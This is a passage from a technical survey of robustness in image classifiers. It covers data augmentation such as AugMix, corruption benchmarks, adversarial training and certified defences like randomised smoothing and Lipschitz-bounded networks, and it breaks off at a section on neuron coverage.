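A value one standard deviation above the photograph's mean ends up one standard deviation above the painting's mean, so the arrangement of high and low values, which carries the shapes, stays the same. A decoder network then turns the maps back into an image. Since the textures are now arbitrary, the classifier has to learn from shapes.

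Finally, a generative model can produce new training images. This is usually a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images. It can generate images of a requested class, so each one comes with a label.

### AugMix

Simple operations produce more variety when a program applies several in a row, but a long chain can leave the image unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, avoided this by averaging several short chains with the original image. Their algorithm has these steps:

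1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations of random strength, such as a rotation followed by a shear.
2. Apply each chain separately to the original image $x$.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and use them to average the three results into a single image, $x_{\text{aug}}$.
4. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend this image with the original: $m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.
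5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to make a second altered copy.

If the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m$ is 0.4, the final image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain.

The network then processes the original and both copies. With $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for its three predictions and $M$ for their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)} .$$

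If there are two classes and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original and one copy but (0.3, 0.7) for the other copy, the average prediction is (0.7, 0.3). The two matching predictions each have a divergence of 0.116 from this average and the third has 0.339, so JS, the mean of the three, is 0.19. With three predictions, JS can't exceed $\ln 3\approx1.1$, so one badly distorted copy can't dominate the loss as it could with cross-entropy. In AugMix the label loss applies only to the original image, so the copies affect training only through the JS penalty.

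Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness from the list of operations, and used no noise or blur, to keep the training alterations separate from the test corruptions. Averaged over four architectures, AugMix cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, and on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 38.3%. The networks' confidence also matched their accuracy better on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4, and it also lowered the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding stylised images lowered the mCE further, to 64.9 in the paper's table or 64.1 in its text, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

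These were records in 2019. The ablations, in which Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of the method, are of more lasting interest. The table gives the percentage error for one architecture.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with JS penalty | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed chains, with JS penalty (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

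Random variety alone accounts for 63% of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C and 56% on CIFAR-100-C. Mixing the chains adds more, and so does the penalty, though part of the penalty's effect may come from showing the network three images instead of one. More mixing doesn't always help, since combining AugMix with mixup raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. Researchers have since added other losses to AugMix, including one that raises neuron coverage.

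The same paper also reports results for blurred pooling, an architectural method that Zhang designed to make networks more stable under shifts. A ResNet-50 with blurred pooling had an mCE of 73.4, about the same as training on stylised images (73.3) or with AutoAugment (72.7). Its clean error was slightly lower than the standard network's. On the ImageNet-P sequences in which the image slides sideways, the standard network changed its label 43% as often as AlexNet. Blurred pooling reduced this to 34% and AugMix to 25%, though AugMix had an advantage because translation is one of its training operations.

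### Stylised and synthetic images

The 2025 paper on stylised images combines style transfer, synthetic images and TrivialAugment. About half the images in each training batch come from a diffusion model, and many of them take on the style of one of 1,000 paintings.

Stylising synthetic images makes them look less realistic. Researchers usually judge generated images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features between generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. On CIFAR-100, stylising 40% to 50% of the synthetic images gave the best accuracy, even though it raised the FID from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1. Siedel and colleagues think that generated images have good shapes but flawed textures, and that style transfer replaces the textures.

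The table shows their ablation, with accuracy in per cent. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images.

| Training images | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Synthetic | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Stylised | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
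| Stylised, TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

TrivialAugment contributes most to accuracy on corrupted images and takes almost no extra compute. Style transfer raises that accuracy by about four or five points, but makes training two to three times slower. Synthetic images mainly raise clean accuracy, especially on TinyImageNet. That gain may come partly from extra real data, because the diffusion model that generated the synthetic TinyImageNet images was trained on the much larger ImageNet.

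The new method's accuracy reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C with twice as much training, Random Erasing and added noise. On TinyImageNet-C, with only the extra training, its accuracy is reported as 50.86% in the abstract and 50.15% in the results table. The previous best method, NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with noise and a form of mixup, reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% on the same datasets with the same amount of training. The new method's lead is small on CIFAR-10-C and large only on TinyImageNet-C, and each of its figures is the best of three runs.

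Several additions that help elsewhere failed here:

- Mixup and CutMix together lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on TinyImageNet.
- AugMix's JS penalty changed it by +0.2, −0.8 and −2.9 points, although the network processed three times as many images.
- Random Erasing and noise helped on the CIFAR datasets but cost 0.8 points on TinyImageNet.
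- An automatic search that varied the mixture during training did well on clean images but didn't improve on fixed settings for corrupted ones.

The benefits of augmentation methods don't simply add up when the methods are combined, and a penalty that helped AugMix in 2019 may be redundant if the training images are already varied enough.

### Softer labels for stronger alterations

A severely distorted image may no longer show its object clearly, but augmentation normally keeps the label at 100% for the correct class. Label smoothing lowers this target, for example to 90%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Siedel and colleagues studied an adaptive version in the earlier of their two 2025 papers, which lowers the target further the more strongly the image is altered. They set the amount from people's accuracy on distorted images, from another network's accuracy or from a simple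 curve.

Softer labels usually helped when training used only one alteration. On CIFAR-100, they raised clean accuracy with Random Erasing from 75.7% to 76.2%. Softening the labels for TrivialAugment's operations never raised clean accuracy by more than the variation between runs, and some versions lowered it. As the researchers added the operations one at a time, the benefit shrank and then became a loss, especially on corrupted images. The most aggressive curve, which lowers the label's confidence to chance level when the alteration is strongest, reduced accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 62.6% to 60.0%.

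The conflict was clearest with random crops, where softer labels raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.6% to 78.0% but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 46.1% to 43.5%. Siedel and colleagues suggest that uncertain labels make it harder to learn invariance. This explanation fits the training objective, since giving an altered copy a lower target trains the network to respond to it differently than to the original.

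### Do the gains depend on resemblance to the test?

The simplest way to improve a corruption score is to train on the test corruptions. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and scored each network on its own corruption. Their method also penalises the network if corruption changes which regions of the image it bases its answer on. It achieved an mCE of 54.0, compared with 64.1 for AugMix in their tests. But AugMix used one network for all 15 corruptions and trained on none of them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either method would handle an unfamiliar one.

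Leaving the test corruptions out of training may not be enough to make the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with different operations and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations helped a lot, but colour operations didn't help at all, probably because the training, like AugMix, averaged several altered copies of an image. Averaging a picture with shifted copies of itself makes it look blurred, even though blur isn't on the list of operations.

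To measure such resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of a network trained without these operations. If $h(x)$ is that layer's output for image $x$, a transformation $t$ has the average effect

$$e(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest of many sampled augmentations $a\in A$:

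$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|e(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[e(c)]\big\| .$$

Suppose a corruption has the average effect (3, 0). One method produces the effects (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2), and another always produces (1, 0). The first method's average effect is (0, 0), which is 3 away from the corruption's average, compared with 2 for the second method. But the first method's nearest sample is 1 away, while the second's is 2 away, so the first method is more similar to the corruption by minimal sample distance.

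An experiment by Mintun and colleagues supports using the nearest sample. They trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero, so a network apparently needs only a few similar examples.

They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, with brightness among the exceptions. The links between operations and corruptions made visual sense. Including solarisation, which can create bright spots, brought the training images closer to impulse noise, and including sideways shifts brought them closer to motion blur.

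If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They made the new set, ImageNet-$\bar C$ ("C-bar"), as difficult as ImageNet-C for a network with ordinary training. The table gives ResNet-50's error in per cent. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the improvement over the baseline on the new set as a share of the improvement on the old one.

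| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\bar C$ | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| Learned noise (ANT) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a network that redraws them, after altering the network's internals. Patch Gaussian and AugMix did equally well on the old set, but Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain on the new one. Methods that alter images in a wide variety of ways kept more than half of theirs. The new set isn't simply harder, because five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on it.

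The results also depend heavily on which corruptions the new set contains. Without checkerboards and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the baseline's 57.4%. AugMix still had a small advantage, at 54.3%. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend treating corruptions like any other data, with one set for developing a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. They accept that resemblance isn't the only factor. It doesn't obviously explain the result for stylised images, and the spatial frequencies that a corruption affects also matter.

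### Later tests on the dissimilar set

The 2025 experiments with stylised and synthetic images included the new corruptions. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Gain on CIFAR-100-C | Gain on CIFAR-100-$\bar C$ |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| Synthetic, stylised, TrivialAugment | 23.0 | 15.0 |
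| Random Erasing | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 4.9 | 11.4 |

The first three methods lost between a fifth and a third of their gain. The last two did much better on the new set, and mixup with CutMix almost caught up with AugMix, which had been ten points ahead on the old one. This may also be because the augmentations resemble the corruptions, since the new set's checkerboards hide parts of the image, as Random Erasing does, and CutMix covers part of one image with another. A ranking based on only the original corruptions can therefore underrate a method as well as overrate it.

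Mixup on its own does not hide any part of the image, yet it shows the same pattern on ImageNet. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Suppress and Diversify* that it lowered mCE by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and 8.0 points on ImageNet-$\bar C$. Mintun and colleagues left mixup out of their analysis because it also changes the labels, so it is unclear whether resemblance to the corruptions plays a part.

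The 2026 paper's main contribution is a way to adjust the first layers of a network early in training. After each of the first few passes through the data, the method compares the filters' responses to clean and corrupted images and saves the most stable set of filters found so far. It then keeps the more stable half of that set and replaces the other half with copies of the stable filters that have their channels shuffled and their weights flipped or transposed. Training then continues as usual. The procedure adds almost no training time. The table gives mCE without and with it.

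| Training | ImageNet-C, without / with | ImageNet-$\bar C$, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.7 / 72.4 | 79.4 / 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 / 68.1 | 74.8 / 75.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 75.7 |
| Mixup | 71.7 / 68.1 | 71.4 / 71.1 |

The method helped on ImageNet-C in every row but made almost no difference on the dissimilar set when combined with augmentation. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points in these four cases. Results were better for ConvNeXt, a newer network with a stronger training recipe, whose mCE fell by about three points on both sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the drop in clean accuracy and haven't tested the method on larger models.

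AugMix itself lowered mCE on ImageNet-C by only 3.9 points here, compared with 12.2 in the original 2019 paper and 12.3 in the tests by Zhang, Wang and Zhao. Training length may explain the difference, since the original ImageNet experiments used an unusually long 180 passes. Gains from augmentation depend on the whole training recipe, so they are hard to carry over from one paper to another.

### Large pretrained models

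Large models trained on huge image collections now score far better on ImageNet-C than any ResNet-50 with augmentation. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several of these models, keeping each one fixed and training only a linear classifier on its outputs with ImageNet's training images.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
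| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 40.0 |

DINOv3 makes about a fifth as many errors on corrupted images as AlexNet. Even ResNet-50s trained on the test corruptions make more than half as many errors as AlexNet. High accuracy on clean images only partly explains DINOv3's result, since SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 on clean images but clearly worse on corrupted ones. Training on captions doesn't seem essential, because DINOv3 learned from images alone, while PEcore, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP learned from images with text.

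DINOv3's training has something in common with AugMix's penalty: it rewards the model for describing different crops of the same image in the same way, and it needs no labels. But the model also has seven billion weights, a vast training set and larger input images than a standard ResNet-50, and the comparison can't separate the effects of all these factors. The comparison also omits ImageNet-$\bar C$, so it doesn't show how well the advantage extends to dissimilar corruptions.

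A test of older models gives a less favourable picture. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far nine kinds of alteration, including compression, blur and fog, move the vector with which a model describes an image. For each kind, they altered an image at several strengths, found the two resulting vectors with the lowest cosine similarity, and computed

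$$R=\frac{1-\min\cos}{2},$$

which is 0 if all the vectors are identical and 1 if two of them point in opposite directions. They tested four CLIP models and two versions of DINOv2 and judged them generally not robust, though vision transformers were consistently steadier than convolutional networks of similar size. Glass blur lowered one classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. That classifier used no ImageNet training images and chose labels by comparing images with text.

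The two studies measure different things. A vector can move some distance without crossing the boundary between two classes, and $R$ depends on the two most different versions of an image, whereas mCE averages over all of them. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that average accuracy on altered images fell roughly linearly as $R$ rose, and that the same alterations also made depth estimates less accurate. Further training that rewarded steadier vectors improved robustness without making the models less useful for other tasks.

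## What protects a network against worst-case perturbations?

Random augmentation does little against an attacker, who picks the most harmful perturbation rather than a typical one. Adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations of the training images and trains the network on them. Certified methods design the network, or the way it reaches a decision, so that a calculation can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. Adversarial training achieves much higher accuracy under attack than certified methods, but it doesn't provide such a proof.

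### Adversarial training, step by step

Mądry and colleagues' method minimises the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random starting point within the limit.
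2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD, often for ten steps, to raise the loss on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the altered images, because the updated network has different weaknesses.

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more. With ten PGD steps, training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

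Random noise can't replace the search in step 2. As with the toy classifier of 10,000 pixels, random changes mostly cancel, while an attacker's changes all raise the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the loss were equally sensitive to each, the effect of random noise would have to be $\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx55$ standard deviations above its mean to raise the loss as much as the worst perturbation of the same size. Real gradients are less even, which lowers this number, but millions of random copies would still miss the worst case.

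TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, separates correct answers from stable ones:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big].$$

Like AugMix's penalty, the second term discourages disagreement between predictions, but here the altered copy is the most harmful one the attack can find. On RobustBench, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and a clean accuracy of 84.92%, compared with 44.04% and 87.14% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture. The perturbation limit for TRADES was very slightly smaller. TRADES still needs careful testing, since *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that the method masks gradients under some settings.

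### More images

Adversarial training overfits badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then drops as training continues. More training images are an obvious remedy.

The table shows RobustBench results for WideResNet-70-16 as researchers added training images. This convolutional network has 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width. Accuracies are percentages, and robust accuracy is measured under $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255.

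| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10's training set | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | Extra photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Overlapping teams led by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and Sven Gowal produced the two entries from 2021. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi's team found that augmentations such as CutMix, which had seemed useless in adversarial training, help when combined with averaging the network's weights over the course of training. The team's million generated images therefore account for only part of its result. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal's team scaled up to 100 million generated images and slightly surpassed the 2020 network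 that used extra photographs.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) switched to a newer diffusion model that makes more realistic images. This gained 4.6 points with half as many images, so quality seems to matter as well as quantity. In the experiments on corrupted images, by contrast, repainting generated pictures in arbitrary styles helped even though it made them less realistic.

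Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from network size and the number and quality of training images. With 300 million generated images and a larger network, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy. Their curves level off at about 90%. Some perturbations within 8/255 change what a 32 × 32 picture appears to show, so they estimated that people would also reach only about 90% on the attacked images, which would make 100% the wrong target for this benchmark.

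Generated images can replace almost all of the original training images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the proportion of generated images used to train a vision transformer. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real images only, 73.8% with 90% generated images and 73.6% with generated images only. A diffusion model's internal representations can also help. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training the classifier to match them.

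### The best results

The table gives the top RobustBench entries and two higher published results, all under AutoAttack. The ImageNet leader's figures are those in *VanillaBench*.

| Test | Network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, RobustBench leader | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |
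| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse, RobustBench leader | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | ViT-g/14, Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The RobustBench figure for ImageNet may be too high. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. On CIFAR-10 it appeared to raise the leading network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack cut that to 73.10%, below the network's original score. RobustBench records a similar correction on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%, which again means the add-on gave no gain.

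Wang, Li and colleagues obtained their ImageNet record by cutting the compute needed for adversarial training enough to use it on more than a billion web images. Most of the training uses images shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and two PGD steps, followed by much shorter phases with larger images and three steps. In a smaller test, using one step instead of three in the long first phase gave the same robust accuracy with half the compute. The web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each altered image to a vector that a fixed text model produces from its caption.

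They also separated the effect of more varied images from that of longer training. When they added 13 million images but kept the total number of training samples the same, a large transformer's accuracy under PGD rose from 54.7% to 56.1%, and its clean accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Among pairs with exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at $L_\infty$ 8/255, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 at $L_2$ 0.5, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These gaps are approximate because the ordinary networks' figures come from published papers with different training recipes. They may also be too small where only the adversarially trained network used extra training images.

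Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A simplified version of their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the class label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.05 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages 500 times the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses it is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can shift that average to −500 times the label, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. The strong feature is too large for the attacker to reverse. A robust classifier must therefore rely on it, which limits its accuracy to 90% however much data it is trained on.

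Real images may contain weak features of this kind, but the example doesn't show how much accuracy they account for. In the WideResNet-70-16 results above, generated images raised clean accuracy by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. A strict trade-off would not allow both to rise, so much of the early loss of accuracy must have come from too little data or imperfect training. The remaining gap in clean accuracy can be small. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, and one that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained adversarially with 20 million generated images has 92.44%.

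Clean accuracy also reveals little about where the errors under attack come from. Robust error is the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack plus the share it gets right until an attacker perturbs them. For Wu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, these shares are 4.2% and 20.8%. The $\beta$ in TRADES is meant to shift the balance between them, but when Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 on a smaller transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

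### Which architectures respond best?

Larger networks gain more from adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255 for networks of different sizes that the two 2021 teams trained with generated images.

| Network | 1 million images (%) | 100 million images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
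| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 66.10 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58 | – |

Going from 70 to 106 layers at the same width added only 0.4 points. Width still seems to help at this scale. Bartoldson and colleagues gained 2.1 points by going from WideResNet-82-8 to WideResNet-94-16, though the wider network is also slightly deeper. Extra capacity is of little use without enough data. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues gained just 0.2 points by replacing a large transformer with a huge one, but the same change added 2.2 points with the additional 13 million images and longer training.

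Smooth activation functions may improve robustness by strengthening the attack used in training. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient can change abruptly after a tiny step and make the attack less effective. The slope of a smooth function such as SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, changes gradually. On the leaderboard, a WideResNet-28-10 with an adjustable version of SiLU scores 61.55%, against 60.73% in the table above. But it trained on about six times as many generated images, so its higher score doesn't show that the activation function helped.

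Whether convolutional networks or transformers are more robust depends on the amount of training data. Wang, Li and colleagues trained both with the same recipe and measured their accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at $L_\infty$ 4/255. With ImageNet alone, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B beat the transformer ViT-B/16 by 54.2% to 52.5%. With 400 million web images added, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L among larger models, by 62.2% to 58.5%.

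Wu and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 once they had 50 million generated images. Their ViT-B/2, which cuts the image into 2 × 2 patches, reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many weights. To check whether the lead came from the different optimiser they had used, they tried it on a WideResNet-28-10, which improved by only 0.1 points. Their record of 74.97% is less informative about architecture because it came from a larger transformer trained for 10,000 epochs. At 2,000 epochs, that transformer reached 72.17%.

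Small design choices also affect robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used a few ordinary convolutions in place of the layer that cuts an image into patches, and found that this made both transformers and ConvNeXts more robust.

### Randomised smoothing

A network that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for almost any classifier $f$. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

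$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the majority answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64 .$$

The guarantee holds because moving the image only moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and the image moves straight towards it, which lowers $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. In the example, a move of 0.64 gives $\Phi(1.28-1.28)=0.5$, where the two classes tie.

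Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) notes that this takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image and leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, that a certificate is wrong. Because of the computation required, researchers often certify only a small subset of images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them, used 250 images from ImageNet.

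Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, a test with a 0.1% error rate can show only that $p_A$ is at least about 0.99993, so the radius is at most about $3.8\,\sigma$. MNIST results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) show this limit. With $\sigma=0.25$, basic randomised smoothing certified 69.0% of digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. With $\sigma=0.5$, it certified 70.6% at 1.0 and none at 2.0. More noise allows a larger radius but also makes images harder to classify.

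### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input:

$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2\le K\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Let $z$ be the vector of class scores, and let the top class $a$ lead class $b$ by a margin $m=z_a(x)-z_b(x)$. A perturbation reduces this margin fastest if it lowers $z_a$ and raises $z_b$ by equal amounts. If each score moves by $t$, the score vector moves by $\sqrt2\,t$ and the margin shrinks by $2t$, which is $\sqrt2$ times as much. The new margin is therefore at least $m-\sqrt2K\|\delta\|_2$, and class $a$ stays ahead of $b$ as long as

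$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

The smallest margin between the predicted class's score and that of any other class determines the certified radius. With $K=1$ and scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.4, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes one ordinary pass through the network, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

Finding a small enough $K$ is difficult because the constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 20 layers could double a change, the bound would be about a million and the certificate would be worthless. Designers therefore use layers that preserve a vector's length, especially orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect it.

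Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt from such parts. They proved that a convolution of a single channel, with wrap-around borders, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero weight of +1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the feature map and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The training updates keep the matrices orthogonal and require little enough computation to be practical for networks with up to two billion weights.

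In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt fourfold raised certified accuracy at $L_2$ 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

*LiST* (2026) explains that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, and its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an $L_2$ radius of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer has 86.06% accuracy under AutoAttack at a larger radius of 0.5. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 41.2% at 0.14. A version trained for larger perturbations has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at 1.0 and a clean accuracy of only 41.0%.

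The gap between LipNeXt and the transformer could arise because certificates miss many images that are in fact safe, or because networks that allow certificates are weaker classifiers. Separating these explanations requires certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same network. RobustBench lists both for a small certified network from 2020, at $L_\infty$ 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the certificate missed almost no safe images. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Lipschitz-bounded networks may also be weaker because, according to *LiST*, fixing $K$ at 1 often limits what a network can represent and keeps it from producing the wide margins that certificates need.

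The certified radii are also small by the standards of adversarial training. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, an $L_2$ radius of 0.14 allows each to change by at most about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step, while the usual $L_\infty$ test allows eight steps.

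## What is neuron coverage, and can a network be trained to raise it?

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates above a threshold. Researchers introduced it to judge how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network. Some later made it a training objective, reasoning that a neuron inactive on every training image may cause mistakes when an unfamiliar image activates it.

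### The analogy with software testing

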